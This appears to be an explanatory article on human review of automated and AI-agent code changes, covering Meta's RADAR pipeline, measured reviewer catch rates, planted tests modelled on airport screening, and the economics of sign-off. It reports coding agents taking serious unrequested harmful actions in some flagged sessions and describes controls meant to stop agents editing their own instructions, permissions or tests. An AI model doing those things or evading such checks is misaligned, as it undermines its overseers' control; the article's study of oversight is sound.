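# Human review of automated changes: reviewer load, sampling rates, written reasons and the value of sign-off

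## What human arbitration of automated changes is

Human arbitration of automated changes means having people decide the cases that software cannot settle alone when it alters code, configuration, rules, records or machine-learning models. Configuration means the settings that control how a program runs, and a rule might be a line in a firewall or a spam filter. An *automated change system* is software that proposes and applies such changes with little human work per change. Some of these systems follow a fixed script. Others are AI agents, programs built on a language model that take an instruction, edit several files, run tests and submit the result. An *autonomous optimiser* is an automated change system that picks its own changes to raise a measured score, such as an agent that keeps rewriting a program to make it faster.

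*Arbitration* in the strict sense is a human decision that settles a case where the automated parts produce conflicting results or cannot resolve it. *Sign-off* is human approval required before a change takes effect. An organisation may require sign-off even when every automated check agreed and there was nothing to arbitrate.

Most of the evidence about the practice comes from programming, where a proposed change has a standard form. To propose a change to a project on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, a developer or an agent opens a *pull request*, which is a set of edits with a description, submitted to the people who run the project. Reviewers then comment, ask for corrections, approve or refuse. *Merging* the pull request after review makes the edits part of the project's main version. Many companies release merged code in stages, so it does not always reach users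 at once, but merging is usually the last point at which a reviewer can stop a change simply by refusing it.

Machines now write much of the code that passes through this process, though estimates of the share vary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its filing for a stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) gives several reasons for caution: the filing does not define a contribution, the figure comes from internal records that no outside party has verified, and the figure is good advertising for a coding tool that Anthropic sells. Across GitHub, agents drafted over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17%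 in March, according to the platform's yearly report on its own data, *Octoverse* (2026), as cited in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. Amplifying (2026), an outside tracker, found public signs of an agent on only 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests in data of 1 December 2026. Part of the gap may arise because an agent's work need not carry a public mark, so an outside tracker can miss it.

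### The path of a change

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's RADAR system handles changes from people, scripts and AI agents. For example, an agent might be asked to remove dead code, which is code the program no longer uses. The agent starts from a runbook, a prompt that engineers wrote in advance for this one type of change. It makes the edits in a sandbox (an isolated working environment), runs its own verification steps, and submits the result.

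The change then goes through automated checks. Fixed rules exclude, for example, changes to code covered by the US law on financial reporting and changes from any source without a record of safe ones. Next, a statistical model scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident, a failure in the live service. For a runbook with a good safety record, the cut-off lets through the safer half of all changes. Finally, a language model checks the edits for warning signs such as a logic error or an exposed password. It can accept the change only if every edit belongs to a category that Meta regards as safe and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

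If the dead-code removal passes all of this, it can merge without anyone having read it, which is called *automatic release*. RADAR first holds the merge for a set time, during which a human reviewer can reject the change but isn't required to review it.

If any check fails, the change goes to a person. *Escalation* means sending a change to a human reviewer because a rule, a conflict or a risk score flagged it. A *conflict* is a disagreement between two automated checks, between two changes, or between a change and a rule. For example, the statistical model might rate the removal as safe while the language model finds that another program still calls the supposedly dead code. The reviewer then arbitrates by deciding which model is right. Conflicts between changes are harder to notice, because two edits can each pass every test alone but break the program when combined.

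A third route is release with a chance of *random audit*, in which people review changes picked at random from those that nothing singled out for review. The *sampling rate* is the share of these unescalated changes that people audit. At a sampling rate of 5%, a change that passed every check has a one in twenty chance of human review, before or after its release depending on the scheme. For a single change, this hardly differs from automatic release, but the audits give whoever runs the scheme evidence about changes that nobody had reason to suspect. Adams and colleagues describe no random audit at Meta. Some changes by human programmers there do get a review after merging, but the outcome of the checks determines which ones.

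Other automated change systems need the same routes in different proportions. The simplest case is the codemod, a script that makes the same mechanical edit wherever it applies, such as replacing an old function with its successor across millions of lines. At Meta, people approve a codemod of this fixed kind once, as a script, and its individual edits then skip the language model's review because the script fully determines them. When a language model writes the edits, each may come out differently, so approving the codemod is not enough and RADAR checks every edit. The difference matters for large migrations, in which a company moves its code from one framework to another, because agents now do some of this work too. Google's chief executive has said that a complex migration took a sixth of the time it would have needed a year earlier, but Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new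 code is AI-generated* (2026) calls this type of claim "pretty impossible to fact-check".

Dependency updates look even more routine. Nearly every program relies on libraries that other people maintain, and GitHub's tool Dependabot opens a pull request when a project should move to a newer version of one. Developers merged more than 30 million of these pull requests in the year to September 2026, @IT reports. The visible edit is often a single version number, but it brings in all of the library's new code, which the reviewer will probably never open. Reviewers therefore rely mostly on automated tests. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* lists what a submission of new code can trigger: tests, a check that existing features still work, a scan for security holes, and a check that the new code fits with the rest of the project.

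Edits to configuration and rules are also short, but their effects can reach further than those of ordinary code. Many projects now contain files that tell AI agents how to work in them. An agent with permission to edit every file in such a project can edit its own instructions, which affect every change it proposes afterwards. Meta excludes certain configuration files from automated review when the changes have human authors. It also bars runbooks with "test" in their names from merging automatically, so that no agent alters the test infrastructure without human oversight. At Anthropic, automated changes extend to the models themselves. According to Business Standard, Claude generates and processes training data and automates evaluations and safety audits.

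### The three jobs of review

Organisations use human review to stop harmful changes, to measure how many get through, and to make someone answerable. A change counts as harmful here if the organisation would have refused it had it known the effects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists other uses of review, including transferring knowledge and training newcomers. A team that stops reading its code loses these benefits whether or not anything breaks. People who propose human review as a safeguard nearly always have one of the first three purposes in mind, but often do not say which.

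Review can stop harmful changes and measure how common they are among released changes, and each purpose has its own rate. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful changes sent to reviewers that they stop. The *escape rate* is the share of released changes that are harmful. A team can have excellent reviewers and a high escape rate if the harmful changes never reach them.

A scheme that relies on escalation alone may stop many harmful changes, but its owners usually learn almost nothing about the ones that no check flagged. They have to use later damage to infer how often harmful changes get through. Meta does this. Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed by RADAR cause production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and that engineers undo them at a third of the rate. But RADAR selects changes for low risk, so some difference would appear even if its checks prevented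 nothing, and Adams and colleagues note that engineers may repair a fault without anyone recording an incident. The share of changes that people accept is an even worse guide. In September 2026 developers merged 90% of agent-drafted pull requests within two weeks, against about 86% of the rest, according to @IT, but either good work by the agents or careless review would produce that result.

Random audit, by contrast, leaves nearly all unflagged harm in place when the sampling rate is low, but it can support an estimate of how much there is, provided that the auditors recognise harm when they read it. An organisation can measure their catch rate with *planted tests*, which are changes known to be harmful that someone places in the review queue in a way that does no harm.

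Answerability requires only a person's name on the decision, not a high catch rate or a measurement. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely reports developers' complaints that colleagues now simply approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments. The evidence is anecdotal, as Gergely says. If the complaints are accurate, they describe *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Such approval still puts a name on the record and may even satisfy a legal duty of human oversight.

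*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies human involvement by what the person's answer can alter, which shows how little influence such an approval can have. It borrows from the theory of computation and treats the person as an oracle, a source that a machine consults at certain points. In *trivial monitoring* the person can only let the machine proceed or halt it. In *endpoint action* the machine does its part and then hands over to the person, whose choice becomes the result. In *involved interaction* the two take turns, and the person's answers steer the work along the way. The paper's example is a route planner, which can present one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver from the start.

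Plain sign-off is trivial monitoring in this scheme. Chiodo and colleagues regard the power to halt a process as a real safety function, but they think sign-off is especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and reviewers who lack the courage to say no. Code review can involve more than sign-off. The agent that writes changes at Meta revises them in response to reviewers' comments, which is much closer to taking turns. Where the human role is minimal, Chiodo and colleagues warn of what the literature calls a *moral crumple zone*, in which the person absorbs the blame for a failure and the faulty system stays in use.

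Someone can also be answerable for a change that has no human reviewer. A human programmer's change is eligible for RADAR's automated review only if its author belongs to a rotation of engineers on call for the service. The author is then responsible for the change, whether or not anyone else read it.

When an agent writes a change, it can be unclear who the author is. Agarwal and colleagues found that in public GitHub projects, 40.1% of agent-written pull requests were examined by no human other than the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable share for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work. The distinction makes little difference to answerability, because the developer knows what they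 asked for and their name is attached to the change. It probably matters more for stopping harm, because someone who misjudged the task when setting it may well misjudge the result in the same way.

All three jobs draw on the same hours, so the time a reviewer spends on random audits is taken from escalated changes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) already describes human attention as the bottleneck for what agents produce there.

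### An example with assumed numbers

How to divide those hours depends on the quantities involved, which a small example can illustrate. All its numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic and don't describe a real organisation.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Changes that the system proposes | 1,000 a day |
| Harmful changes among them | 10 a day |
| Reviewers | 5 |
| Review time per reviewer | 300 minutes a day |
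| Time for one careful review | 15 minutes |
| Careful reviews that the team can do, given these times | 100 a day |
| Changes that the automated checker flags | 60 a day, of which 7 are harmful |
| Changes that the checker does not flag | 940 a day, of which 3 are harmful |
| Catch rate of a careful review | 60% |

The volume is modest by current standards (RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 changes in a day). The example is deliberately unrealistic in one respect, because it states how many changes are harmful. Nobody who runs such a scheme knows that number, and much of the difficulty of designing one comes from not knowing it. Stating it lets readers compare how many harmful changes a given arrangement of reviewers would find with the total.

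Two of the other assumptions are optimistic. Real changes vary in size, so a fixed 15 minutes will be too long for some and far too short for others. The 60% figure applies only to careful review, where the reviewer spends the full 15 minutes reading.

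## How often reviewers catch a harmful change, and how to measure it

The 60% catch rate in the example above was an assumption. Anyone running a real scheme has to measure their own catch rate, along with the *false alarm rate*, which is the share of reviewed harmless changes that the reviewer rejects. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything or avoid false alarms by approving everything.

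Organisations usually record the share of changes that reviewers approve, but this doesn't give the catch rate or the false alarm rate. In the example, the checker flags 600 changes over ten days, and 70 of them are harmful. Suppose one team reads them all, stops 42 harmful changes and wrongly rejects 18 harmless ones. A second team reads none of them and rejects one in ten at random, which on average stops 7 harmful changes and 53 harmless ones. Both teams approve 90% of the changes, but the first has a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of about 3%, while the second has 10% for both.

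Let *h* be the share of changes that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The share of changes that reviewers reject is then *r* = *hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*. An approval rate gives *r* but not *h*, *c* or *f*. With an estimate of *h*, it also gives an upper limit on the catch rate, because *c* cannot exceed *r*/*h*. For example, if reviewers reject 3% of changes and 10% are harmful, they catch at most 30% of the harmful ones.

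### An experiment with one dangerous command

Anthropic has directly measured the catch rate for one narrow kind of approval. Its coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before running a command or modifying a file. In a newer setting, auto mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares user approval with auto mode on the same dangerous commands.

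A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

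The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts only for chance in who took part, runs from about 11.6% to 15.8%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, with an interval of about 87% to 91%. The programmer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have let 11% through.

The testers would have made little difference as a second check after the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. This is a rough estimate at best, because people might behave differently if they saw only the commands the classifier had allowed.

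Catch rates also fell as sessions went on. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Each session contained only one swapped prompt, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start, which would explain some of the drop.

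Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier. This makes the 89% hard to interpret, since a classifier that blocked nearly everything could match it. Auto mode evidently doesn't do this, since about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses it, include a blocked action, though how many of those blocks were mistaken is unknown. In ordinary use, people reject only 3% of permission prompts, so if almost all prompts are harmless, their false alarm rate can't be much above 3%.

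Users approve the other 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex, though it concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands that should be approved. It is more telling that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and a rejected plan need not have been harmful, but users can clearly say no when a question seems worth their time. Many had also stopped answering permission prompts altogether, since a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them.

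Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

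This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flags auto-mode sessions more readily, for example because a blocked command looks suspicious, the harmful share of those flagged sessions falls even if auto mode is no safer.

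The experiment has limits too. Anthropic sells the product and published the figures to justify changing its default setting. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, although knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. It is unclear how many of them program for a living, since they are "professional testers" in the article but "paid developers" in a chart caption that Willison quotes.

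More importantly for the design of a review scheme, the study tested permission prompts rather than code reviews. The tester sees one command and clicks within seconds, whereas a reviewer may spend a quarter of an hour on a change, which ought to raise the catch rate. But the command in the study was obviously dangerous, and a harmful code change may contain a single wrong condition among hundreds of correct lines. The study doesn't show which difference matters more, so 13.6% is no better an estimate for the worked example than 60%. It does show that an assumed rate can be wrong by a factor of four or more. At 13.6%, the example's reviewers would stop about one of the seven harmful changes flagged each day, instead of about four at the assumed rate.

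Even among work from 2025 and 2026, it is hard to find experiments that count how many faults people catch when they review AI-written code in full. Explanations of why reviewers miss things have to come from older research on people who inspect luggage, medical scans and the output of machines.

### Why reviewers miss harmful changes

*Vigilance* is sustained attention to something that seldom happens, and people lose it over time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same thing in Claude Code users as "approval fatigue", where they stop paying close attention to what they approve. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. They attribute most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering.

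The rarity of harmful changes itself makes them easier to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The same paper lists later studies that found this *rare-target effect* with baggage images, mammograms and road hazards. Experts are also affected. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

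People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare because they want more evidence before answering yes, not because they become less skilled at spotting them. In a yes-or-no judgement, psychologists call the amount of evidence a person wants before answering yes the *criterion*, and the ability to tell a target from everything else *sensitivity*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by a large amount (1.8 standard deviations), with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies tended to report the most extreme results.

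A reviewer who raises her criterion for rejecting changes will miss more harmful ones, even if she is as good as before at telling them from harmless ones. Suppose that how suspicious harmless changes look to her follows a bell curve, and that harmful changes follow the same curve two standard deviations higher. If she rejects everything above the midpoint between the two averages, she catches 84% of harmful changes and rejects 16% of harmless ones. If weeks of harmless changes lead her to raise her criterion by one standard deviation, she catches 50% and rejects about 2%. One reason to measure both rates is that a fall in false alarms can look like an improvement when the catch rate has dropped too.

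Most of these experiments used simple pictures, such as a letter T among many Ls, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold for code. If the effect does occur in code review, its size will depend on how common harmful changes are in each queue. In the worked example, 7 of the 60 flagged changes are harmful (nearly 12%), but only 3 of the 940 unflagged ones are (about 0.3%). The same reviewers could therefore catch a decent share of the harmful changes that are escalated but a poor share of those in random audits, so each queue needs its own measurement.

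Automation bias would cause reviewers to miss harmful changes even if such changes were common. A reviewer who sees that every test has passed, or that a usually reliable agent wrote the change, may rely on that instead of reading the change carefully. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experimental literature in 2010 and found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it, which suggests that reminding reviewers to read carefully is a weak main safeguard.

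The evidence is thinner for code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites work by Ji and colleagues reporting that developers over-trust generated code, skip critical review and rate it as more secure than human-written code despite evidence to the contrary. It also cites a count by Schreiber and Tippe, who found a detectable security weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 files attributed to AI tools in public GitHub projects, with the highest rates in Python. Many such weaknesses would never cause harm, but the count suggests that trust in a clean-looking change is often misplaced.

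### Measuring the catch rate with planted tests

Airports have had to solve the same measurement problem, because real bombs are so rare that a screener's record can't show whether they would spot one. They use *threat image projection*. While a screener checks X-rays of passengers' bags, software occasionally adds a stored image of a weapon to one of them, or inserts a complete image of a bag containing a weapon, and records the screener's response.

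The EU's rules for threat image projection, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), suit code review well. Under the version in force in the UK in January 2023, nothing may warn screeners that a test is coming, and they must get a message afterwards whether they found the threat or missed it. Screeners log in individually, and the system keeps their results for at least 12 months. Only authorised staff can reach the settings, and the authorities must check that the images are realistic and up to date. Where the system inserts complete bags, the library must be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same bag twice within a year.

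#### Building the tests

Realistic test images are hard to make. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% of the images looked artificial in some specific way or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These defects appeared in 65% of the images where the software had projected a weapon onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those where it had projected one into a bag.

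A fault planted in an unrelated code change will stand out, so it is better to build the whole change around the fault, with a plausible purpose, a matching description and the usual author. Changes that the organisation merged and later undid are a good starting point if someone adapts them to the current code so that nobody recognises them. A set made only of these would be too hard, because they all got past a reviewer. Including faults that reviewers caught makes the set more representative.

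A test change should also reach the reviewer the same way a real harmful change would. In the escalated queue, it should be one that the automated checks flag, shown with the warning they produce. In random audits, it should pass every check. A fault that the checks would have blocked before review can't show how often reviewers catch harmful changes.

Whoever designs a test of reviewers should define beforehand what counts as a catch. A reviewer who rejects a harmful change over a badly named variable has stopped it without noticing the fault, and may let the next harmful change through. It takes little extra work to record both whether the reviewer rejected the change and whether they did so for the right reason.

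None of this measures false alarms. To measure them, the organisation needs to review changes it knows are harmless, such as adapted versions of old changes that have run for months without trouble. The reason for each rejection matters here too, because code reviewers also send harmless changes back over style. Similarly, researchers at one European airport could not work out a false alarm rate because screeners also pulled bags aside for things like oversized liquids.

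#### What to tell reviewers

Reviewers should know that planted tests exist, roughly how common they are and who sees the results, but never when one is coming. If the programme were kept secret, the secret would probably come out the first time someone caught a test, and the programme would lose the goodwill of the reviewers, whose honest comments it depends on.

Keeping individual tests secret is difficult. In *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), officials describe covert tests in which people tried to carry prohibited items through airport checkpoints. Local staff ran these tests and struggled to find people the screeners would not recognise. When an outside contractor ran the same type of test at 40 airports, screeners did worse than the local results had suggested. In a software team, the person who plants test changes should not be a reviewer or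 report to the reviewers' manager, and the changes should come from accounts that also submit ordinary work.

After each decision on a test change, the reviewer should be told that it was a test and where the fault was. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets help people find real ones. In one experiment, people found 68.7% of rare targets without planted ones and 74.4% with them, and false alarms did not increase. The improvement was mainly in finding targets that resembled the planted ones. In another experiment, people got no better at finding a type of target that was never planted.

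Testing reviewers with planted faults changes how often they catch faults. The measured catch rate applies to reviewers who regularly see planted faults, and it may fall if the tests stop. If most of the planted faults are exposed passwords, reviewers will learn to look for exposed passwords, so the mix of faults should reflect the harm the organisation most fears.

#### Keeping the tests harmless

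Anthropic's vendor could easily make its test safe because it altered only what the tester read. A planted code change can also be made safe if the merge system keeps a list of planted changes, hidden from reviewers, and refuses to merge anything on it whatever the reviewer decides. This block must not depend on the planter remembering to withdraw the change.

Other people and agents may still find the planted code and copy it or build on it. Whoever planted it can limit this by closing the change as soon as the reviewer decides, and by setting an expiry time in case nobody reviews it. Searching the main version for the planted lines will show whether any got through. The organisation should also keep the tests out of the data it uses to train its risk models, so that the models aren't trained on harm that never happened.

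#### How many tests

The number of planted tests needed depends on the precision wanted. For a 95% margin of *m* around a catch rate *c*, the usual approximation is *n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) / *m*². With *c* at 60% and *m* at 10 percentage points, *n* is about 92. The table applies the formula to the example's team, assuming someone plants two tests a day. These tests take half an hour of the team's 25 daily hours of review and replace two random audits.

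| Margin around a catch rate near 60% | Planted tests needed | Working days at two tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| ± 20 points | 23 | 12 |
| ± 10 points | 92 | 46 |
| ± 5 points | 369 | 185 |

Testing can reveal a low catch rate sooner than it can confirm a high one. If reviewers caught 60% of harmful changes, the chance that they would catch five or fewer of 20 planted changes is under 0.2%. If they caught them at the rate of Anthropic's testers, five or fewer would be the normal result. Two weeks of testing is enough to tell these two cases apart.

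The 92 tests give one rate for one team and one queue. Measuring a separate rate for each kind of fault, with the same margin, takes about 92 tests per kind. Judging individuals takes even more. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million projected threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They calculated the *reliability* of the scores, which is the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups, took an average of 125 tests per screener in a half-year. For decisions that affect a person, such as compulsory retraining, the usual advice is a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 tests.

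In the example, each reviewer would see two planted tests a week, so reaching 214 would take more than two years. The number needed would change if code reviewers differ from one another more or less than screeners do, which they may. Even so, a team of five should use its planted tests to measure the team as a whole.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with results from covert tests, which used real objects in real bags. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the object. But the airport's screeners found only 79% of the objects in covert tests, less than expected from their scores on projected images. Planted tests are therefore better for tracking whether a team is improving than for measuring its true catch rate, which is probably lower than the measured one.

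The tests also have to keep running. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no projection results in 2013, partly because new X-ray machines were incompatible with the software and staff had switched the tests off. The federal agency in charge had no routine way to detect the missing results. It issued new procedures in October 2016.

### When the catch rate is low

A low catch rate may be due to flawed tests. US airports re-examine any test image that screeners miss unusually often, to check whether it is unrealistically hard, and replace images that nearly everyone finds. A software team can show the test changes that reviewers miss most often to an engineer who knows where the fault is, and ask whether a reviewer could have found it with the information on screen.

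If the tests are fair, the next step is to find out whether reviewers looked at the faulty lines. Becker and colleagues tracked eye movements to separate targets that people never looked at from those they looked at but failed to recognise. Planted targets reduced the share never looked at from 17.8% to 12.5%, and made no clear difference to failures of recognition. Many review tools log which files a reviewer opened, so they can be used to make roughly the same distinction. A reviewer who never opened the file probably needs more time or fewer changes, while one who read the faulty lines and approved them lacks knowledge or context that extra attention won't supply.

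Shorter sessions are a sensible first step against lapses of attention. Airport screeners usually leave the X-ray monitor after about 20 minutes, and the low catch rate after 50 prompts in Anthropic's study also supports shorter sessions, though neither fact establishes the right length for code review. Sending reviewers fewer harmless changes should also help, because harmful ones would then make up a larger share of what they see. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved the detection of rare ones, but how often a target appeared still had a larger effect.

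Several obvious remedies for the rare-target effect have worked poorly in laboratory experiments. Forcing people to answer more slowly did not fix it, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Having two people search together helped in some experiments but not in others. There is therefore little evidence that a compulsory delay before the approve button becomes active, or a second signature, would help reviewers catch harmful changes.

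More frequent planted tests, with feedback, have better support, although Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item makes the rare-target effect worse. That is probably because constant feedback on ordinary items almost always confirms that nothing was there, so people learn how rare targets are. Feedback on planted tests leads them to expect targets more often. A review tool should therefore tell people which test faults they found or missed, but not send them a daily message that all of yesterday's approvals turned out fine. Frequent tests with feedback may increase false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no increase, but bursts of frequent targets with feedback did raise false alarms in earlier experiments by Wolfe and colleagues.

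If the catch rate stays low after all this, the organisation should stop counting sign-off as a barrier for that type of change. It can have an automated check block such changes, or move the human decision to a point where people engage with it, as Claude Code's users seem to do with plans. Anthropic chose an automated check for commands. Its classifier now decides, and control returns to the user when the agent is stuck, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It gives no catch rate for that kind of review, so organisations that follow the advice would need to plant tests there too.

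## Choosing which changes go to a person

Once an organisation has measured its catch rate, it can work out what a review is worth. Suppose a change has a chance *p* of being harmful, and the harm would cost *L* dollars. Releasing the change unread then costs *pL* on average. If a reviewer with catch rate *c* reads it first, the average loss falls to *p*(1 − *c*)*L*, but the organisation also pays *r*, the cost of the reviewer's time and of the delay. Review therefore saves *pcL* and costs *r*, and a change should go to a person when

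*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*.

*L* includes only the loss that stopping the change before release would prevent. If engineers can undo a fault as soon as they notice it, *L* is the damage done until then plus the cost of the repair.

In the worked example, suppose a reviewer costs $100 an hour and delay costs nothing. A 15-minute review then costs $25. A review pays for itself when the loss is greater than *r*/(*pc*).

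| Type of change | Chance of harm | Break-even loss if reviewers catch 60% | Break-even loss if they catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the checker | 7 in 60 | $357 | about $1,600 |
| Not flagged | 3 in 940 | about $13,000 | about $58,000 |

Flagged changes to a live service are clearly worth reviewing, because almost any of them could do $357 of damage. An unflagged change is worth reading only if it could do a great deal of damage.

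The rule ignores false alarms. If the false alarm rate is *f* and each mistaken rejection costs *K* in rework, (1 − *p*)*fK* should be added to *r* on the right-hand side. At a false alarm rate of 3% and $100 of rework, that adds less than $3 per review.

A more serious problem is that the rule treats each change separately, so it may require more hours of review than the team has. If every unflagged change put $20,000 at risk, all 940 would qualify, and reading them would take 235 hours a day, while the team has 25. Once reviewers have no spare time, reading one change means missing harm they could have stopped elsewhere in the same minutes. They then use their time best by starting with the changes where *pcL* is highest per minute of reading.

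### Careful review or a quick look at everything

Requiring a person to review every change leaves very little time for each one. The five reviewers in the example have 1,500 minutes a day. If they carefully read only the 60 flagged changes, they use 900 minutes and stop 4.2 of the 7 harmful ones among them. If they divide all 1,500 minutes among the 1,000 changes, each one gets 90 seconds. If reviews that short catch 13.6% of harmful changes, the rate for Anthropic's testers, the team stops 1.4 a day.

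Skimming's one advantage is that it reaches the three harmful changes the checker missed. It would stop more harm than careful review if it caught more than 42% of harmful changes. That looks hard, because reviewers would have to keep 70% of their careful catch rate in a tenth of the time. They would also face a stronger rare-target effect, since one change in a hundred would be harmful instead of about one in nine. Nobody seems to have measured the catch rate of a 90-second code review, so 42% is a threshold to test against.

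The result depends on the checker as well as the reviewers. Careful review does well here because the checker flags only 6% of the queue, and those changes include 7 of the 10 harmful ones. If it flagged 60 changes at random, they would include 0.6 harmful ones on average, and skimming everything would stop more harm even with a catch rate of 13.6%. With the example's other numbers unchanged, careful review stops more harm than skimming if at least three of the ten harmful changes are flagged. Careful review also leaves 600 minutes that can go to random audits of unflagged changes.

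### Fixed rules on reversibility and reach

The simplest way to choose changes for review is to list the kinds that always need it. Useful lists cover changes with a large *L*, meaning those that can't be undone or that affect many users or systems. Anthropic ships auto mode with more than twenty such rules, including rules for deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logging, altering the agent's own permissions and releasing code to production, although a match normally blocks the action instead of sending it to a person. These rules don't need an estimate of *p*, so they still work on new kinds of change that no risk model has been trained to score.

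Fixed rules for choosing which changes go to a person can misjudge a command, because the same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. Sending code to a company's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may be a leak. A command that discards unsaved edits is harmless if there are none. Anthropic now gives its classifier some of these facts, including whether the destination is public and whether a project has unsaved work. A rule about reversibility can also mislead when the edit is reversible but its effects are not. An engineer can restore a one-line pricing formula in a minute, but that doesn't undo the orders customers placed at the wrong price.

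People also tend to loosen rules that interrupt them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed all shell commands and another 43% who allowed general-purpose tools such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Auto mode suspends these broad permissions while it is on. Any organisation that relies on fixed rules should track who can edit them and what exceptions have built up.

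### Conflicts between checks

Conflict-based routing sends a change to a person when two checks disagree about it. Disagreement is a reasonable sign of doubt, and nobody has to estimate a probability or a loss. But if both checks pass a harmful change, no one reviews it.

How often both checks miss the same harmful change depends on how similar their mistakes are. If each check misses 20% of harmful changes and the misses are independent, both miss 4%. If they miss exactly the same changes, both miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. Two checks that each miss a share *m*, with a correlation *ρ* between their misses, both miss *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*). A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the figure for independent checks. The conflict log can't be used to estimate *ρ*, because it has no entries for changes that both checks miss.

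Software checks often miss the same errors because they rely on the same tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), 6,973 proposed fixes to Django, a framework for building websites, had passed their tests, but a stricter later check rejected 1,162 of them (16.7%). Some of those rejections may be mistaken, but a second check using only the original tests would have flagged none of the 1,162.

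#### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening provides better measurements, because cancers that appear later show what the people reading the mammograms did not flag. In the UK, two people normally read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall.

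Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with an AI system made by Google. They used past mammograms from about 45,600 women at two London centres, with 39 months of follow-up. Twenty-two readers then worked in pairs to arbitrate the cases that would have arisen with a human second reader and with the AI.

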